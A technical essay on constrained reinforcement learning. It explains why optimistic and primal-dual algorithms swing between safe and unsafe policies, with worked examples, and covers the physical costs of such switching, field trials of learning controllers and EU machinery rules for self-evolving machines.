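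With a doubling rule, B in the two-policy example would run for 9 episodes in a row instead of 3. Its next turn, once A had 800 trials, would last 18. Boone and Gaujal replace the doubling rule with one that ends bad periods sooner, so the reward lost after a switch to a bad policy grows logarithmically with the time since the switch rather than linearly. OptCMDP avoids the problem by replanning before every episode.

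### How fast the swings fade

OptCMDP's policy always meets the cost limit in the most favourable model, so it can exceed the limit in reality only by the difference between that model and the truth. With high probability, every true cost lies inside its interval, and the optimistic figure is then at most two widths too low. If $w_k$ also includes the uncertainty about transitions,

$$\big[V_c(\pi_k) - d\big]_+ \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_k(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

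This bound applies to each episode separately, without cancellation between episodes. A similar bound holds for reward. Because the planner always allows $\pi^*$, the optimistic reward of $\pi_k$ is at least $V_r(\pi^*)$. Its true reward falls below $V_r(\pi^*)$ by, again, at most about two widths per step.

Adding up the widths gives the rate. An action that the learner takes $n$ times contributes

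$$1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \le 2\sqrt{n},$$

so the total over $K$ episodes grows like $\sqrt{K}$. Efroni and colleagues prove strong regret and strong violation of this order for OptCMDP. As Müller and colleagues point out, algorithms based on linear programming had these strong guarantees when the known bounds for primal-dual methods still allowed cancellation.

The same reasoning limits how many times a particular unsafe policy can run. In the example, the estimates were exact, so a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.2 could run only while its width was at least 0.2, which allowed 25 trials. If the estimates can be wrong by a full width, the policy can run only while twice its width is at least 0.2, which allows 100 trials.

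Chen and colleagues show that no algorithm can always beat the square-root rate in their setting, even when every wrong corner is clearly worse. They compare two problems whose largest safe actions differ by a small amount of about $\kappa$. A learner needs about $1/\kappa^2$ rounds to tell them apart. Until then, any choice loses reward in one problem or breaks the limit in the other, by an amount of order $\kappa$. Setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{T}$ makes the total over $T$ rounds about $\sqrt{T}$. This error comes from the slow drift of the right corner, so it consists of many small deviations, whereas B's returns are a few large ones.

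### What the bound allows early in learning

A strong bound limits the number of badly unsafe episodes, but they could all come at the start. Suppose the bound is $50\sqrt{K}$ and no episode can exceed the limit by more than 5. For the first 100 episodes, the bound is at least as large as the worst possible total, so it doesn't restrict violations in those episodes. In practice, the constant rises with the number of states, actions and steps, so the uninformative period can be much longer.

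The method naturally produces early violations. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and an untried action has a width of 1, its optimistic cost is zero or less. A new learner therefore cannot rule out any action, however dangerous, and tries those that appear most rewarding.

*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers problems without a cost limit, treats the first $K^\gamma$ episodes as having insufficient data and assumes the worst possible loss, $H$, in each. With $K = 10{,}000$, $H = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, the first 100 episodes add 1,000 to the regret bound. This is a minor term for a simulator, but a physical machine might not survive those 100 episodes.

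### Planning with a random plausible model

Posterior sampling is the main alternative to optimism for exploration. The learner keeps a probability distribution over models of the system, called the posterior, and updates it as data arrive. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) explains that an optimistic algorithm maximises reward over a set of plausible models, while posterior sampling draws one model at random from the posterior and plans as if it were true.

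The policy can therefore change between two draws even if the data have barely changed. In the two-policy example, suppose the planner must choose A or B, and the posterior for each reward and cost is normal, centered on the true value, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 trials of A and 9 of B, the sampling planner would choose B at random in about 11% of draws, whereas the optimistic planner would always choose B. In about 12% of draws, neither policy would appear to meet the limit.

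An algorithm that plans with sampled models needs a rule for samples in which no policy appears safe. In such cases, the algorithm in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy, 2024) switches to pure exploration and heads for the state with the fewest visits. An earlier algorithm instead ignored the cost limit and optimised reward alone. On a problem with two states, the new algorithm's average cost fluctuated around the limit, while the earlier one violated it severely because it never collected the data it needed. The new algorithm can still alternate between two quite different modes of behaviour until it has explored enough. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) adds some pessimism by planning for each sampled model under a tightened cost limit.

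*An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2022) compared two posterior sampling algorithms with optimistic ones on small grid worlds. In two of the worlds, a rover had to limit how often it entered steep cells. An algorithm that, like OptCMDP, is optimistic about both reward and cost found the best behaviour there fastest. In the third world, the learner had to get past a box without pushing it into a corner too often. The optimistic algorithms settled on the safe detour after about 600,000 steps and never found the better mixture of the detour and the direct route. Both posterior sampling algorithms found it, but the difference in average reward was small.

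The comparison does not show which approach changes its policy more, because the published curves are averages over 30 or 100 runs. In the same comparison, one posterior sampling algorithm used a Lagrange multiplier and computed only deterministic policies. Each of these could be far from the best policy, even though the mixture of all of them converged.

### Newer versions of optimistic planning

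The newest refinement makes the bonuses depend on how variable the rewards are. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) introduces an algorithm called SVAE for problems in which the expected cost of every action must stay below a threshold. A low-cost step cannot make up for a high-cost one in the same episode, so the planner can work backwards from the last step and doesn't need a linear program or randomised policies.

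Before each episode, SVAE builds a set of candidate actions for every state. An action stays in the set if its optimistic cost is below the threshold and every next state seen so far still has a candidate action. With high probability, this keeps all the safe actions, along with unsafe ones that the data have not yet ruled out. SVAE then picks the candidate with the highest optimistic reward.

The reward bonus has one part that depends on the observed variance and shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and another that shrinks like $1/n$. If rewards and transitions show no variance, only the second part remains. This can prevent some of the jumps. With a reward width of $1/n$ in the two-policy example, A's optimistic reward would be 0.61 and B's 0.51, and the planner would not return to B at all. (SVAE's actual bonus has a large constant, so it would need more data to reach this point.)

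SVAE does not use the observed variance for costs. An action that causes a rare accident shows no variance in cost until the first accident happens, so a bonus based on variance would make it look reliably safe. Zuo and colleagues also work out how many trials it takes to rule out an unsafe action. If its expected cost is above the threshold by a gap $\Delta$, the number is about $1/\Delta^2$, or 25 for a gap of 0.2. If the action itself has a low cost but leads with probability 0.01 to a state whose only action has that gap, the number is about $25/0.01 = 2{,}500$, and the action may remain a candidate during all those trials.

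For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the total violation is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2,$$

ignoring logarithms. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this is about $63\sqrt{K} + 40{,}000$. The worst possible total is $10K$, so the bound becomes informative only after roughly 4,400 episodes, and later still once constants and logarithms are included. If every action that breaks the threshold does so by at least some fixed gap, the violation grows only with powers of $\log K$. Zuo and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret, which shows that the difficulty of identifying unsafe actions costs reward even when safe policies have no variance at all.

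Other work from 2026 changes the limit the planner uses. Liu and colleagues relax the limit by a fixed amount if small violations are acceptable and tighten it by a fixed amount if they are not. Because the amount doesn't change during learning, the policy the algorithm is trying to reach doesn't change either. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses a safety margin that shrinks over time. The algorithm's strong violation grows logarithmically, but its strong regret is of order $K^{5/6}$. For a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for a bound of order $\sqrt{K}$.

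## Why the Lagrange multiplier makes a policy alternate between safe and unsafe

The jumps that optimistic planning causes become rarer as data accumulate, but a primal-dual method can keep swinging between safe and unsafe policies for as long as it runs, even when every reward, cost and probability is known exactly. This happens because the policy and the Lagrange multiplier respond to each other. *SGPC* (2026), a method for steadier training of neural-network policies, still reports severe oscillations in reward and cost for primal-dual training, especially when the policy is close to the cost limit. If the limit reduces the achievable reward, the best policy's cost is exactly at the limit, so training is supposed to end up where the oscillations are worst.

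### The plain updates

In their plainest form, primal-dual methods change the policy and the multiplier once per episode, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s)\, e^{\eta Q_k(s,a)}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \big[\lambda_k + \eta\,(V_c(\pi_k) - d)\big]_+.$$

Here $Q_k(s,a)$ is the expected total of $r - \lambda_k c$ over the rest of the episode if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_k$. The first rule shifts probability towards actions with higher $Q_k$. The second raises the multiplier $\lambda_k$ by $\eta$ times the amount by which the policy's cost exceeded the limit, or lowers it by $\eta$ times the amount by which the cost fell below the limit, but never below zero. Müller and colleagues also cap the multiplier at a maximum value.

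When the policy is a neural network, the policy rule becomes a gradient step on the network's parameters, and the multiplier rule stays the same. According to *CSPO* (2026), which proposes another training method, this scheme underlies many safe learning algorithms, including PPO-Lag (PPO with a Lagrange multiplier).

### One full cycle

The drone has two actions at the corner. Cutting it gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, going wide gives a reward of 0.4 and no cost, and the cost limit is 0.3. The best policy cuts with probability 0.3, and the optimal multiplier is 0.6. After each episode, the policy update multiplies the odds of cutting by $e^{\eta(0.6 - \lambda_k)}$, so the odds grow while the multiplier $\lambda_k$ is below 0.6 and shrink while it is above.

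The table shows a run with $\eta = 0.5$ in which the drone starts with the best policy but a multiplier of zero. The learner knows all the rewards and costs.

| Episode | Expected cost | Multiplier | What is happening |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 | Cost has no price, so cutting becomes more likely |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.21 | The policy is unsafe and the multiplier is rising |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.68 | The multiplier has passed 0.6 and the cost peaks |
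| 12 | 0.50 | 1.33 | The policy is turning cautious but is still unsafe |
| 15 | 0.23 | 1.48 | The policy is safe again and the multiplier peaks |
| 19 | 0.06 | 1.17 | The multiplier is falling but still above 0.6 |
| 24 | 0.03 | 0.51 | The multiplier has dropped below 0.6 and the cost is lowest |
| 28 | 0.05 | 0.00 | The multiplier has reached zero |
| 32 | 0.14 | 0.00 | Cutting becomes more likely again |
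| 36 | 0.35 | 0.00 | The policy is unsafe and the next cycle begins |

The multiplier peaks seven episodes after the cost. It is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising until the policy is back within the limit, and by then it is far too high. The policy then overcorrects, and the cost falls below the limit. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, likewise reports that a large phase shift between the cost and the multiplier can cause this oscillation.

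In this run, an engineer can learn more from whether the multiplier is rising or falling than from its value. The policy is most dangerous when the multiplier is at 0.68 and rising, and most cautious when it is at 0.51 and falling.

Averages over the cycle look good. Over the first 35 episodes, the expected cost averages 0.26, within the limit, and the expected reward averages 0.56, close to the best possible 0.58. Yet 13 of those episodes break the limit. The running total also explains why the weak violation stays small. Adding up the multiplier's updates gives

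$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \le \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}.$$

In the example, the multiplier never exceeds 1.5, so the weak violation always stays at or below 3. The strong violation grows by about 3 every cycle and reaches around 300 after 3,500 episodes, or about 100 cycles.

A smaller step does not help much. With $\eta = 0.05$, a cycle takes roughly 300 episodes instead of 35, but the expected cost still swings between about 0.08 and 0.60.

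### Why the updates circle the solution

The Lagrangian for the corner has a simple form. Write $x = q - 0.3$ for the error in the probability of cutting and $y = \lambda - 0.6$ for the error in the multiplier. Then

$$L = 0.4 + 0.6q - \lambda(q - 0.3) = 0.58 - xy.$$

The policy maximises $L$, which means minimising $xy$, while the multiplier's rule maximises $xy$. Optimisation researchers have long used this game, $\min_x \max_y \, xy$, as a test case. Its solution is $x = y = 0$. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, repeat a short proof that plain gradient steps never reach it. If both sides step at once, the updates are

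$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta y_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + \eta x_k.$$

Let $D_k$ be the distance from the solution at step $k$, so that $D_k^2 = x_k^2 + y_k^2$. Squaring the two updates and adding them produces the cross terms $-2\eta x_k y_k$ and $+2\eta x_k y_k$, which cancel and leave

$$D_{k+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)\,D_k^2.$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows about 1.64 times in 100 steps.

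Each step is at right angles to the line between the current point and the solution, so the point circles the solution while moving slightly outwards. One lap takes about 63 steps at $\eta = 0.1$ and increases the distance by 37%. At $\eta = 0.01$, a lap takes about 628 steps and increases the distance by 3%. No step size makes the point spiral inwards. If the multiplier update instead uses the newly updated policy, the point stops spiralling outwards but still circles the solution forever.

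The averages behave quite differently. Since $y$ grows by $\eta x_k$ at each step, the average of $x$ over $K$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} x_k = \frac{y_K - y_0}{\eta K},$$

and a similar formula holds for $y$. After 100 steps at $\eta = 0.1$, the average point is only about 0.26 times as far from the solution as the starting point, although the latest point is 1.64 times as far. For the averages to converge, however, the step must shrink as the planned run gets longer. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{K}$, the last point is always about 1.65 times as far away as the first, while the average point is at most $2.65/\sqrt{K}$ times as far. If the step stays at 0.1 for 1,000 steps, the distance grows 145-fold and even the average point ends up 1.4 times as far away as the start.

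In a real CMDP, probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the multiplier cannot be negative. These bounds stop the spiral from growing without end, and at the corner it settles into the repeating cycle in the table. They also keep the averages close to the solution at a fixed step, within an error that shrinks with the step. (The policy rule in the table changes the odds rather than the probability itself, so its path is a distorted loop instead of a circle.)

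The same rotation can occur when an episode has several steps, because the Lagrangian is still linear in the multiplier and in the occupancy measure (the probabilities of visiting each state and taking each action there). It is no longer linear in the action probabilities.

### A faster policy still flips

An engineer might try to remove the lag by letting the policy learn much faster than the multiplier changes. In the extreme case, the policy adapts fully to every new multiplier. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a monitoring task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. Each region has its own multiplier, which rises while the robot spends too little time there.

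If both multipliers are below 1, the best response is to be in the middle as often as the rules of movement allow, which is half the time. If one multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other, the best response is to stay permanently in the region it applies to. None of these policies meets both requirements. If both multipliers equal 1, every policy is equally good, as at the corner when the multiplier is 0.6.

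In the experiment, the policy alternated between extremes even without any lag. The robot's probability of staying in the first region jumped from 0 to 1 in the same round that the region's multiplier passed 1. The robot spent an average of exactly a third of its time in the region over the whole run, but no single round met the target.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues then ran an ordinary primal-dual method, which improves the policy one gradient step at a time. It showed the same switching, but with a long delay. The multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, so the temporary violations were larger. Updating the policy faster therefore makes the swings smaller but does not end them. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual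 Methods for Constrained MDPs* that methods are difficult to tune when they update either the policy or the multiplier much faster than the other.

Ties like the one in the monitoring task are common. For any fixed multiplier, at least one deterministic policy is optimal. If the best policy for the CMDP has to randomise, it ties with a deterministic one at the optimal multiplier. A small change in the multiplier breaks the tie, usually in favour of a policy that is too risky or too cautious.

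### More data do not stop the cycle

The plain updates contain no visit counts or confidence widths, so they have no uncertainty term that shrinks with more data. Lu and colleagues show that the policy can oscillate even without uncertainty about rewards. Stated in terms of costs, their test problem has a risky option with a fixed reward and cost of 1 and a safe option with a fixed reward and cost of 0. The cost limit is 0.3, so the problem matches the drone's corner with no reward for going wide. A standard primal-dual method still oscillated over a run of 1,000 updates.

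On an unknown system, a primal-dual method with optimistic estimates has both problems. Müller and colleagues tested this combination on a small random CMDP with 5 steps per episode. They made reward and safety conflict by setting each action's cost to its reward plus a little noise. They tried six step sizes between 0.05 and 0.2, with five runs of 4,000 episodes for each, and reported the best.

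Even the best version of the plain algorithm kept breaking the limit, so Müller and colleagues conclude that its strong regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. A larger step made the policy oscillate faster but did not change the size of the swings, much as in the corner example. A second plain algorithm, which computes the best policy for the current multiplier before each episode, had the same problem with strong regret.

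Optimism is unlikely to explain the later swings in this experiment. The exploration bonus for each combination of state, action and step was $0.08/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits. By the end, the algorithm had visited each combination 160 times on average, which gives a bonus of about 0.006, compared with rewards of up to 1. A regularised version of the same algorithm, with the same kind of bonus, settled.

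The two causes therefore look different in a training run. Jumps from optimistic planning become rarer as the confidence widths shrink, while a multiplier cycle repeats at a fairly steady pace, with the multiplier rising whenever the cost is over the limit. In a simulator, an engineer can also test for the cycle directly by giving the algorithm the true rewards, costs and transition probabilities. Any swings that remain cannot come from uncertainty about the system.

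### Walking or lying on the ground

The same alternation appears in neural-network policies for simulated robots. Moskovitz and colleagues trained Walker, a two-legged robot, to walk while keeping its height below a limit, and repeated the experiment with several limits. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over random seeds. In a single run, however, the robot alternated between walking normally, which violated the height limit, and lying on the ground, which satisfied the limit but didn't move it forward.

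Moskovitz and colleagues' damped method, ReLOAD, found a good compromise, a kneeling walk that moved forward while staying under the limit. The plain method typically ended training at one extreme or the other.

Other tasks produced similar pairs of behaviours. In Reacher, a simulated arm has to keep its tip in a target zone while meeting a speed requirement. The plain method either held the arm still inside the zone or whirled it in a circle regardless of the zone. In the game Catch, a paddle has to catch falling balls without spending too long on the left side of the screen. The paddle caught the balls but stayed too long on the left while the multiplier was rising sharply, and it didn't go after balls that fell there when the multiplier dropped.

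Averaging the policies is much harder with neural networks. Moskovitz and colleagues built a problem with two states in which reward and cost are identical and the limit is one half. Its Lagrangian again reduces to the $xy$ game. When the policy was a table of action probabilities, the plain method oscillated but its running average converged. They then used a neural network and averaged its parameters, but the result did not converge because averaging a network's parameters does not average its behaviour.

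### When the cycle does not appear

If reward and safety hardly conflict, the best policy without a limit is already safe. For example, suppose going wide at the corner earned 1.2 instead of 0.4. The drone would learn to go wide at any multiplier, and the multiplier would fall to zero and stay there. Müller and colleagues point out that independently drawn random rewards and costs tend to produce such easy problems, so they made the two conflict on purpose.

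Moskovitz and colleagues argue informally that an extreme limit also prevents the cycle. If the limit equals the lowest possible cost, $V_c(\pi_k) - d$ is never negative, so the multiplier can only rise and the policy becomes steadily more cautious. If the limit equals the highest possible cost, the multiplier can only fall, and the policy ends up pursuing reward alone. In the Walker experiment, intermediate height limits caused oscillation, but the most extreme ones did not.

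The policy can settle if there is only one best policy at the optimal multiplier, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note. This can happen when extra risk brings diminishing returns. Suppose the drone can choose any cost $c$ between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of $\sqrt{c}$. At a multiplier $\lambda$ above one half, the best choice is $c = 1/(4\lambda^2)$. With a limit of 0.25, the optimal multiplier is 1. A slightly low multiplier then makes the cost slightly too high, instead of switching the drone to the most dangerous policy. If the policy always makes the best choice and the multiplier starts at 0.8 with a step of 0.5, the cost falls from 0.39 to 0.33 to 0.30 and continues towards 0.25 without overshooting.

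Moskovitz and colleagues found that an earlier study had chosen extreme limits for a widely used set of simulated robot tasks in order to avoid oscillation. A steady learning curve on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method would be steady at an intermediate limit.

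## What changing behaviour costs a physical system

A machine whose expected cost alternates between 14 and 6 has the same average as one that stays at 10. Whether the alternation does more harm depends mainly on how quickly damage grows with cost and how much of the machine's state carries over between episodes.

### Damage that later caution cannot undo

Irreversible damage does not by itself make alternating between risky and careful episodes worse than steady behaviour. A drone with a 1% chance of destroying itself in each episode survives 100 episodes with probability 0.366. If the chance alternates between 2% and zero, the probability is 0.364.

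When damage grows faster than cost, alternating between high and low costs does more harm than a steady cost with the same average. Engineers commonly model metal fatigue with a power law, where damage might rise with the cube of the load. If the cost measures load, a steady cost of 10 does 1,000 units of damage per episode, while alternating between 14 and 6 does 2,744 and 216, an average of 1,480. The alternating machine would wear out in about two thirds of the time. Thresholds have a similar effect. A motor may tolerate any temperature up to its rating and burn out above it, so a few hot episodes can destroy a motor that would have survived constant moderate use.

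*Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) quantifies damage to Leo, a two-legged walking robot. The damage came from falls and from gearbox fatigue, which builds up when a motor reverses and the gear teeth cross the small gap between them and strike again. Of the exploration methods compared, adding random noise that drifts smoothly over time gave the highest reward but the most falls. A method that ties each action to the previous one drastically reduced fatigue, but the robot still fell often. A single measure of damage would hide this trade-off, because a change of policy can reduce one kind of damage and increase the other. The comparison concerns exploration from step to step, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing the policy between episodes.

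### Wear from abrupt commands

The best measurements of harm from unsteady commands also come from within single flights. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues trained drone controllers to give smoother commands, which cut power consumption by almost 80% on a real quadrotor. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) describes earlier controllers that flew smoothly in simulation but sent rapidly oscillating commands to the motors in real flight, heating the motors and draining power. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) warns that such oscillation can end in mechanical failure, but this is a possible effect, whereas the heating and power use were observed.

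Changes between episodes should cause much less wear of this kind. Suppose one policy hovers at a thrust of 0.50 and the next at 0.60. Switching between them adds one jump of 0.10 per episode, while a single policy that oscillates by the same amount at every step of a 1,000-step episode adds about 1,000. The exceptions are policies that change during operation and commands that start or stop heavy equipment, where even a few extra switches a day can matter.

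### When the state carries over

Switching between two policies can also make a system unstable even if each policy is stable by itself. Control theorists call a system that changes between several rules of motion a switched system. In the simplest case, two numbers describe the state, such as a position error and a speed error, and each policy multiplies them by a fixed matrix at every step:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

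The first policy doubles the second number, moves it into first place and sets the second place to zero. The second policy does the same with the places swapped. Applying either policy twice brings any state to zero, so $A_1A_1$ and $A_2A_2$ are both zero.

Alternating the two policies from the state $(0, 1)$ makes the state grow. The first policy produces $(2, 0)$ and the second turns that into $(0, 4)$. Each pair of steps multiplies the state by 4, so after ten steps it is 1,024 times as large. An engineer who tested either policy alone would have seen every error disappear almost at once. The order also matters, because from $(1, 0)$ the first policy takes the state to zero, where it stays.

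The standard remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which each policy must run before the next one takes over. Liberzon and Morse discuss it in *Basic Problems in Stability and Design of Switched Systems* (1999), a survey of this field. In the example, two steps are enough. More generally, suppose that $n$ steps of any one policy leave the state at most $C\rho^n$ times as large as before, where $\rho$ is below 1 and $C$ allows for temporary growth. A stay of $\tau$ steps then shrinks the state if

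$$C\rho^{\tau} < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tau > \frac{\ln C}{\ln(1/\rho)}.$$

With $C = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, each policy must run for at least seven steps. Occasional shorter runs are acceptable if the average run is long enough. No minimum is needed if a single energy-like quantity shrinks under every policy, but the two matrices above have no such quantity, since alternating them makes the state grow.

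All of this applies only when the state carries over from one policy to the next. If someone puts the drone back on its launch pad before every episode, each policy starts afresh and the growth does not occur. Even then, the reset may be incomplete, because it restores the drone's position but does not repair its worn bearings. Without a reset, the expected cost of an episode depends on both $\pi_k$ and the state in which the previous policy left the system.

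Running one policy for an episode of $H$ steps gives a dwell time of $H$ steps, so the danger is greatest when a learner updates its policy faster than the machine settles. A minimum dwell time ensures stability only if every policy is stable on its own, which a learning algorithm rarely guarantees. If the new policy is unstable, a minimum dwell time prolongs the harm, much as the doubling rule did for the bad policy in the two-policy example.

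### Monitors, operators and tests

Changing behaviour can also cause harm through its effects on the people and safeguards around the machine. Engineers may design a backup controller to recover a drone from any speed up to 3 metres per second. If training swings between a policy that flies at 1 metre per second and another that flies at 4, the backup is designed to handle only the first. The average speed of 2.5 is within the backup's limit, so it would not reveal the problem.

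This route is supported mostly by argument, but Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report related evidence in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They ran a learning controller for building cooling systems on two live sites, and first trained its prediction model on records of the existing rule-based controller. The model's predictions had low error but often did not depend on the actions at all, because the old controller had hardly varied them. Some effects, such as how the number of condenser water pumps affects energy use, remained hard to learn even after other fixes. One solution was to train only on the learner's own data, although this left out the old controller's data, of which there was about ten times as much. A safety monitor fitted to one policy's data could have the same weakness when a different policy runs.

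Operators also form expectations, so a worker who has seen a robot arm keep its distance in ten cycles may stand closer in the eleventh. Flageat and colleagues argue that people would probably accept slightly worse performance in return for consistency, but they support this with the imagined breakfast robot, not with a study of users.

To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1% of episodes, an engineer needs about 300 test episodes without a failure. If the policy changes after every episode, each episode tests a different policy, and the 300 successes don't certify any of them. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, raise the same objection to theoretical guarantees that cover only an average or mixture of training policies.

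### Learning controllers in the field

The cooling experiments are a detailed case of a controller that kept changing on real equipment. Luo and colleagues at Google and DeepMind worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. One site was a university campus, and the other combined shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the learner read 50 measurements and set 12 controls, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers. Its reward was the negative of the energy used.

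The policy changed every day. Each night, the learner updated its model with all the data up to the most recent day and used it to choose the next day's actions. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, the learner tried an action that looked promising but uncertain.

These changes were subject to 59 constraints on actions, which the software could enforce exactly, and 24 on later measurements, which it had to predict. To predict those measurements, the learner trained ten neural networks and added the standard deviation of their predictions to the average. It discarded any action for which this sum exceeded the limit. Exploration therefore used optimistic estimates of energy but pessimistic estimates of the constrained measurements.

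Luo and colleagues also limited how often the chillers, which cool the water, could turn on and off. The minimum interval was two hours, or 24 decisions, which works like a dwell time. A separate set of rules chose the number of chillers because the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. If the learner broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or found no permissible action, control returned automatically to the rule-based system. Either team could also switch the learner off by hand. Trane then had to turn it back on, which prevented rapid switching back and forth.

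To compare the two controllers, the researchers alternated them daily in a three-month test at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each switch because the previous controller's effects carried over. The learner used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at the campus and 13% less at the mixed-use building. It satisfied the constraints on measurements most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did.

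These savings came from a sequence of daily policies rather than a single one. They grew during the experiment, possibly because of more data, but possibly also because of software fixes or cooler weather. Luo and colleagues could not test the precautions separately because the plant and the weather kept changing. The experiments show that a controller can change daily under these limits and still work, but not which limits were necessary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise treats them as two field experiments, not as proof of a broad and lasting rollout. It does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that a learned policy was in control.

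In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) took a more cautious approach with the thermal system of a battery-electric vehicle. Their learner chose target values, and an ordinary feedback controller operated the pumps and valves to reach them. Learning started from a target that engineers already knew to be safe.

What they limited was the size of each change. Let $h$ be the remaining margin to the safety boundary. The step is proportional to $1/B$, where, away from a small zone at the boundary,

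$$B = \frac{1}{\zeta}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1+\gamma h}{\gamma h}\right),$$

and $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ are constants that the engineer chooses. With both set to 1, reducing the margin from 1 to 0.1 cuts the step to 29% of its earlier size. At a margin of 0.01 the step is still 15%, so steps shrink far more slowly than the margin, and the choice of constants matters for whether a step can cross the boundary.

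On a vehicle test bench, Garg and colleagues' method came within 2% of the best possible efficiency while handling the safety constraint. In simulation, it needed 28% less experiment time than random exploration. The method treats each target as independent of earlier ones. This assumption is reasonable only if the system has settled after each change, so the method includes a dwell time. It would not carry over directly to a vehicle in traffic, where conditions change before the system settles.

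### Rules for machines that change after sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, though a few of its articles took effect earlier. It replaces a 2006 directive and contains explicit rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". It excludes means of transport by air, motor vehicles that other EU law covers, and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, so an industrial robot is a more typical example of a machine it covers than a drone or a self-driving car.

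Before sale, the manufacturer must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. These provisions do not let a cautious episode make up for a dangerous one. A manufacturer whose algorithm switches between two kinds of behaviour would presumably have to assess both rather than their average.

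Some provisions address the problems of operators and tests. Where relevant, the machine must communicate to operators what it will do and why. For software that performs a safety function in a self-evolving system, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Records of uploaded safety software versions must cover five years.

Under the European Union regulation, a machine that keeps learning after sale does not automatically count as a new machine. A modification is "substantial" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it calls for new protective measures. Whoever makes one must repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a machine meets the requirements. According to the regulation's introductory recitals, the manufacturer's original risk assessment should cover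 foreseen software updates.

Outside assessment is compulsory only when the self-evolving part performs a safety function. If a learned policy plans a robot's movements and a conventional system stops the robot when someone comes near, the policy does not require outside assessment, but the general requirements still apply to the robot.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a policy that no longer learns. Intertek (2025) argues that it can cover even reinforcement learning policies frozen after training, but Intertek is a certification company that sells AI assurance services, so a broad reading is in its interest. The recitals exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen neural network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual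 sense, so one could read the exemption either way.

Official guidance has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page that tracks the European Commission's work, reported in November 2026 that the first chapters were out but that the drafting group had not fully approved the part on AI safety functions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an EU law in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that this change was long contentious.

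### Freezing the policy

Many developers avoid this problem by training in simulation and freezing the policy before deploying it. The policy then cannot change between episodes, test results stay valid as long as conditions don't change, and operators can get used to how the machine behaves. There may be little reason to do anything else for a robot that repeats one task in a controlled factory.

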